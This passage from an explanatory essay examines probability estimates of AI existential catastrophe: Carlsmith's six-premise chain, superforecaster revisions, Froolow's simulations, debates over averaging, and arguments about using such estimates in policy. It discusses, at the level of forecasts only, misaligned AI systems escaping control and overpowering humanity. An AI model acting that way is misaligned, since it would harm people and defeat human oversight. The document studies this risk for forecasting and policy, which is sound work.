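0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. This multiplication does not require the premises to be independent of each other, because each probability already takes the earlier premises as given.

Halving any of the six values halves the estimate, and a single value near zero brings it close to zero. Increases are more limited because no probability can exceed 100%. Raising either the third or the fifth value to 100% would multiply the estimate by 2.5, while the sixth has almost no room to rise.

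Carlsmith gives reasons for each value but calls the numbers subjective and unstable. The first value comes from his own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers with a different forecast to substitute theirs. For the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than humanity losing control of its future. But he also thinks a world that has already suffered that much damage from AI would be in serious trouble. The first consideration lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and no data show how to weigh them.

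In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new values for the premises, so a reader can't tell what changed his mind. He could have become much more pessimistic about making AI safe (raising the third value from 40% to 80%), or somewhat more pessimistic about two different things (raising the third and fifth values to 56% each).

Carlsmith also tried low and high values for all the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. If all six premises had the same probability, it would have to be about 46% to produce the low result and about 86% to produce the high one. So a forecaster who can't choose between "about even" and "very likely" for each premise can't determine the final estimate to within a factor of 40. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

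### How far reviewers moved the result

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review the report. One later group was made up of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They gave much lower values for the last three premises: 25% for the fourth, 5% for the fifth and 40% for the sixth. The next table shows Carlsmith's calculation with their values.

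| Change to Carlsmith's values | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Fourth premise: 65% to 25% | 2.0% |
| Fifth premise: 40% to 5% | 0.6% |
| Both of these changes | 0.25% |
| Both, and sixth premise: 95% to 40% | 0.1% |

Changing only the values for the fourth and fifth premises divides the estimate by 21. Most of the reduction comes from the fifth premise, which concerns whether people could stop AI systems that had already done great damage.

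The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1%, which is higher than their answers to the separate questions imply. Their last three values multiply to 0.5%, so the product of all six could not reach 1% even if the first three were 100%. This can happen when a group's typical answers to different questions come from different people. The estimate therefore also depends on whether we ask a group about the conclusion or about the steps.

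The wording of the question mattered too. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives by 2070. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then, so the chance of both is 2.4%. The assumption that AGI arrives therefore explains part of the gap between 6% and 1%, and the later deadline may explain some of the rest. Carlsmith has said that he did not move far towards the superforecasters' view.

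### Froolow's simulated worlds

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow argued that all such estimates were too high because they used a single value for each step. Froolow entered the essay in a contest that the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization, ran to find out whether its views on AI were wrong. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if AGI arrives, and would have treated a figure below 3% as a major change.

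Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that Froolow took the invention of advanced AI as given and separated AI that escapes human control from AI that somebody deliberately uses to do harm. Froolow then ran a simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, and multiplying the answers. Froolow treated each product as the level of risk in one possible world.

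About a third of the simulated worlds had a risk below 1%, just over half had a risk below 3%, and 7.6% had a risk above 35%. Froolow summarized all the worlds with a geometric mean of 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from averaging the answers to each question first and then multiplying the averages.

The method came from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that our galaxy seems likely to contain many civilizations, yet we have found no sign of any. Earlier researchers had estimated the number of civilizations by multiplying best guesses for factors such as how many planets could support life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used probability distributions instead, because some factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The average number of civilizations could then be very large even with a substantial chance of finding none.

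The average number of alien civilizations is a poor guide to the chance that there are any. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but it would not be surprising to find none, because there is a 50% chance that none exist.

Critics of Froolow's essay pointed out that AI risk differs from the Fermi paradox because the simulated quantity is already a probability, so its average is the overall risk. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the world has a 3% or a 33% risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is 18%.

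### Which average does a bet need?

House insurance poses the same problem as a bet that humanity will be destroyed, except that someone could collect on the insurance. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses. Half have sound wiring and a 0.1% chance each of burning down this year. The other half have faulty wiring and a 50% chance each, and the insurer can't tell which are which.

The arithmetic mean of the two risks is (0.1% + 50%)/2, or 25%. The geometric mean is the square root of their product:

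√(0.001 × 0.5) = 0.022, or 2.2%.

The insurer should expect about 250 fires, nearly all of them in the badly wired houses. If each policy pays $100,000, the claims will come to about $25 million. Premiums based on the arithmetic mean would cover them, but premiums based on the geometric mean would bring in only $2.2 million. Anyone who bets on an event, or decides how much to spend on preventing it, needs the arithmetic mean.

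The geometric mean also gives very low values too much influence. If one house in the thousand could not burn, the geometric mean for the group would be zero. Froolow avoided this problem by changing survey answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, and by averaging odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. For the two kinds of house, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.1%, which is still far too low for the insurer.

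The arithmetic mean has a simple property when the factors are independent. The mean of their product equals the product of their means, or for two factors X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

Widening each factor's distribution without changing its mean does not change the expected risk. It produces more worlds with very low risk, but the few high-risk worlds offset them exactly. Added spread alone therefore can't have reduced the expected risk in Froolow's analysis.

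We can check this with figures that Froolow calculated from the survey, some of them in reply to critics.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each question, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated worlds | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the odds in the simulated worlds | 1.6% |

The second and third rows are almost identical, as the equation implies, even though one uses a single value for each question and the other uses the full spread of answers. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from changing the type of average twice. Switching from a geometric to an arithmetic mean for the separate questions roughly halves the estimate, and switching back to a geometric mean for the simulated worlds divides it by six.

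A geometric mean can still be appropriate for combining several people's forecasts of the same event. One commenter cited two large comparisons in which the geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. Another suggested using it to combine the experts' answers to each question, then using an arithmetic mean for any remaining uncertainty. The problem with Froolow's analysis is that its simulated worlds mix different people's opinions, but the conclusion treats them as levels of risk that might really exist.

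### When optimists are optimistic about everything

Froolow's simulation combines answers from different people as if they were unrelated. In practice, someone who thinks AI will be easy to make safe may also expect people to use it carefully and to regain control if something goes wrong. The equation for two factors then needs another term:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when high values of X tend to go with high values of Y, so positive correlation raises the expected risk. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities allow for one event making another more likely, whereas the covariance concerns our uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

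One critic illustrated the effect with two experts. The first gives each of six steps a 10% chance, which makes the overall risk one in a million. The second gives each step 99%, for an overall risk of 94%. Combining these 12 estimates in different ways gives very different results. If we think one expert is right about every step but have no idea which, the risk is 47%. If we instead assume that either expert is equally likely to be right on each step, independently of the others, each step has an average probability of 54.5% and the overall risk is 2.6%. Taking the geometric mean of the two experts' overall odds gives 0.4%.

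Froolow acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle" to correlated answers but thought the correlations in the survey were too weak to overturn the conclusion. Most of these correlations involved the question of how hard it would be to make AI safe. Merging some of the steps reduced the number of very low-risk worlds but hardly changed the geometric mean.

Another of Froolow's tests suggests a larger effect. Multiplying each respondent's own answers, instead of mixing answers from different people, keeps any correlation between them. The geometric mean then rises only from 1.6% to 2.3%, but the arithmetic mean rises from 9.65% to 17.3%. Missing answers also make the two calculations slightly different, but probably not by enough to explain the near doubling of the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is the average that matters for a bet, and assuming independence was one of the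 choices in the analysis that affected it most.

Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause. If several steps depend on one underlying fact, such as how easy advanced AI is to control, the correlation belongs in the forecast. If it only reflects respondents' gloomy or cheerful moods, mixing their answers might remove some of the error.

A few extreme answers also had a large influence. A critic asked for a version without the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, which removes roughly four people's answers at each end. In that version, the geometric mean was about 7% instead of 1.6%. Froolow accepted this as an important limitation.

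### What the distribution is still good for

Froolow replied to most of the criticism by saying that the choice of average was secondary, and conceded that there was no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean. Froolow's main point was that a funder should look at the whole distribution because different levels of risk call for different actions.

Froolow's own example also involved wiring. A homeowner hears that houses in the neighbourhood have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learns that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for the others. The homeowner should find out who wired their house.

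Froolow's argument about the value of information is better supported. In the simulation, the step that best separated low-risk from high-risk worlds was whether a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, could gain enough power to overcome humanity. The superforecasters' 5% for a similar premise also had the largest effect on Carlsmith's estimate. Research on whether people could contain such a system may therefore be more useful than another estimate of the total risk.

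However, the survey can't show that a third of the possible worlds are low-risk. Suppose one person believes that survival depends on a fair coin toss in 2040, and another thinks AI will be either very easy or very hard to control, with equal chances. Both could answer "50%". Only the second person's uncertainty can shrink beforehand, but the survey asked for single numbers, so it did not record this difference. The spread of the simulated worlds mostly measures how much the respondents disagreed.

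### A chain of steps or several routes?

Carlsmith's argument is a chain of premises, and if any one of them is false, this particular catastrophe does not happen. Some reviewers thought that this structure leads people to underestimate the risk. Their objection concerns structural uncertainty, so no distribution over the six values would address it.

The number of premises may bias the estimate. If a forecaster never gives any premise more than 90%, six premises that are certainly true would multiply to at most 53%, and twelve to at most 28%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak test, because he was already used to thinking about the six premises.

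Carlsmith mentioned two further problems. People may struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. A catastrophe could also happen when a premise is false. For example, a company might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. For this reason, he considered his 5% a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. But he warned that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen.

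Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Carlsmith's report, proposed reversing the argument by treating catastrophe as the default and asking how many things must go right to prevent it. If six things must go right and each has a 61% chance, humanity has a 5% chance of surviving and a 95% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument also multiplies six values with a geometric mean of 61%, but the product is the chance of catastrophe, so changing the structure alone can move that estimate from 5% to 95%.

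Rewriting the same argument in positive terms does not have this effect. Carlsmith did so, saying that humanity avoids the catastrophe if any of the six premises is false, and got a 95% chance of avoiding it. To reach Soares's conclusion, a forecaster has to hold a different belief about the world, that several separate protections are all necessary. Evidence could bear on that belief, for example by showing whether one careless developer could cause a disaster when all the others are careful.

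Froolow examined another structural assumption in a second essay. Carlsmith's model estimates the probability that a series of events will occur, but doesn't account for whether something else will happen first. Froolow changed it to a simulation in which each step takes an uncertain amount of time, and recorded which of three outcomes came first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, or a solution to the problem of making AI safe. Adding time lowered the estimated risk from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

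This result is suggestive but one-sided, because the new model added ways for other events to happen first, which can only lower the risk from AI. Adding more routes to an AI catastrophe would raise it. For example, a second, independent route with the same 9.8% risk would bring the total to 18.6%. Froolow also assumed that researchers would solve the safety problem completely and in one step, which he acknowledged was probably unrealistic. The starting figure of 9.8% is close to the arithmetic mean in the first essay and far from that essay's headline figure of 1.6%.

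The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project is a more ambitious attempt to show the structure. Its researchers built their model in Analytica, a program that displays a calculation as a diagram. Their approach multiplies probabilities where several things must happen together and combines them differently where there are alternative routes, so an argument doesn't have to be a single chain. Readers can see which claims a conclusion depends on and dispute the connections between them as well as the numbers. The missing values still aren't known, and a larger model has more of them.

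### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these estimates at all. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. But they say a government that restricts what people can do must justify the restriction to those it burdens, and a probability estimate alone is not a justification.

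They consider three ways to support a probability. The first is to use past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents involving similar drivers. Nothing in the past resembles the loss of control over superintelligent AI closely enough for this to work. Forecasters sometimes use the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution for comparison, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build such a system or be able to control it.

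The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can estimate how often such impacts occur because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand how frequency changes with size. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which varies enormously from one forecaster to another. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as follows:

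| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, more than 30 times the superforecasters' median. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the written explanations contained only the kind of speculation anyone might engage in, with no quantitative models of the most important steps.

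Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn almost nothing from forecasters' track records about how well they estimate very small probabilities, so trusting those with the best records would not settle the disagreement. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and a second who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the first will score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

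These figures assume that the two forecasters predict different events, so one may get an easier set by luck. If both predict the same events, most of that luck cancels out, and we calculate that roughly 100,000 events would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than anyone could collect for this purpose, so the conclusion holds even though the published numbers overstate the difficulty.

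Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and then spend their time with others who share the worry. Carlsmith acknowledges that this applies to him and his colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens. This is mistaken. The logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their average belief, which is about 25% for someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%.

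### What a government could do with such a wide range

One reply to this critique is that a government can't avoid acting on some view of the risk. Carlsmith argues more generally that what we do often expresses a bet about the future, even when nobody has written down the odds. A government that does nothing about AI risk acts as though the risk is small or the available measures don't work. We saw the same problem with climate rules that count harm without a dollar value as zero.

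A more specific reply is that some decisions don't require an accurate estimate. Suppose a safety measure costs C and would remove a fraction f of the risk, and that avoiding the catastrophe is worth V. The measure is worthwhile if the risk is greater than

C / (f × V).

Suppose V is $100 trillion and f is 1%. A measure that costs $1 billion is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' median (0.38%) and the AI experts' lower quartile (0.25%) both exceed this threshold. A measure that costs $100 billion is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%, which only the AI experts' upper quartile exceeds. Most tournament participants' estimates therefore support the $1 billion measure but not the $100 billion one.

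This supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Their main example of a costly policy is restricting the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A government could not justify a very costly restriction by citing a single risk estimate when other well-informed people give estimates a hundred times lower. The calculation also assumes we know f, the fraction of the risk that a measure would remove, but there is even less evidence about f than about the risk.

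Their objection to numbers without reasons applies less to Carlsmith's report than to a survey. Carlsmith explains every value, so a critic can reject the 40% for the fifth premise, say why, and calculate how the final estimate changes. He published the numbers partly to allow this kind of criticism, since two people who both call the risk "significant" may not notice that they disagree. But the values are still guesses, and splitting one guess into six does not add evidence.

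The same reasoning applies to AI developers who describe a risk as "low" in their safety reports. A word avoids false precision, but readers need to know what it means and which assumption would change it. Suppose "low" means a probability below 1%. If we use Carlsmith's first three values, the superforecasters' 25% for the fourth and Carlsmith's 95% for the sixth, the risk is low only if the fifth value is below 20%. A developer could then write that the risk is low if there is less than a one-in-five chance that AI systems causing over $1 trillion of damage would go on to overpower humanity. Readers who think that chance is higher would know not to accept the rating.
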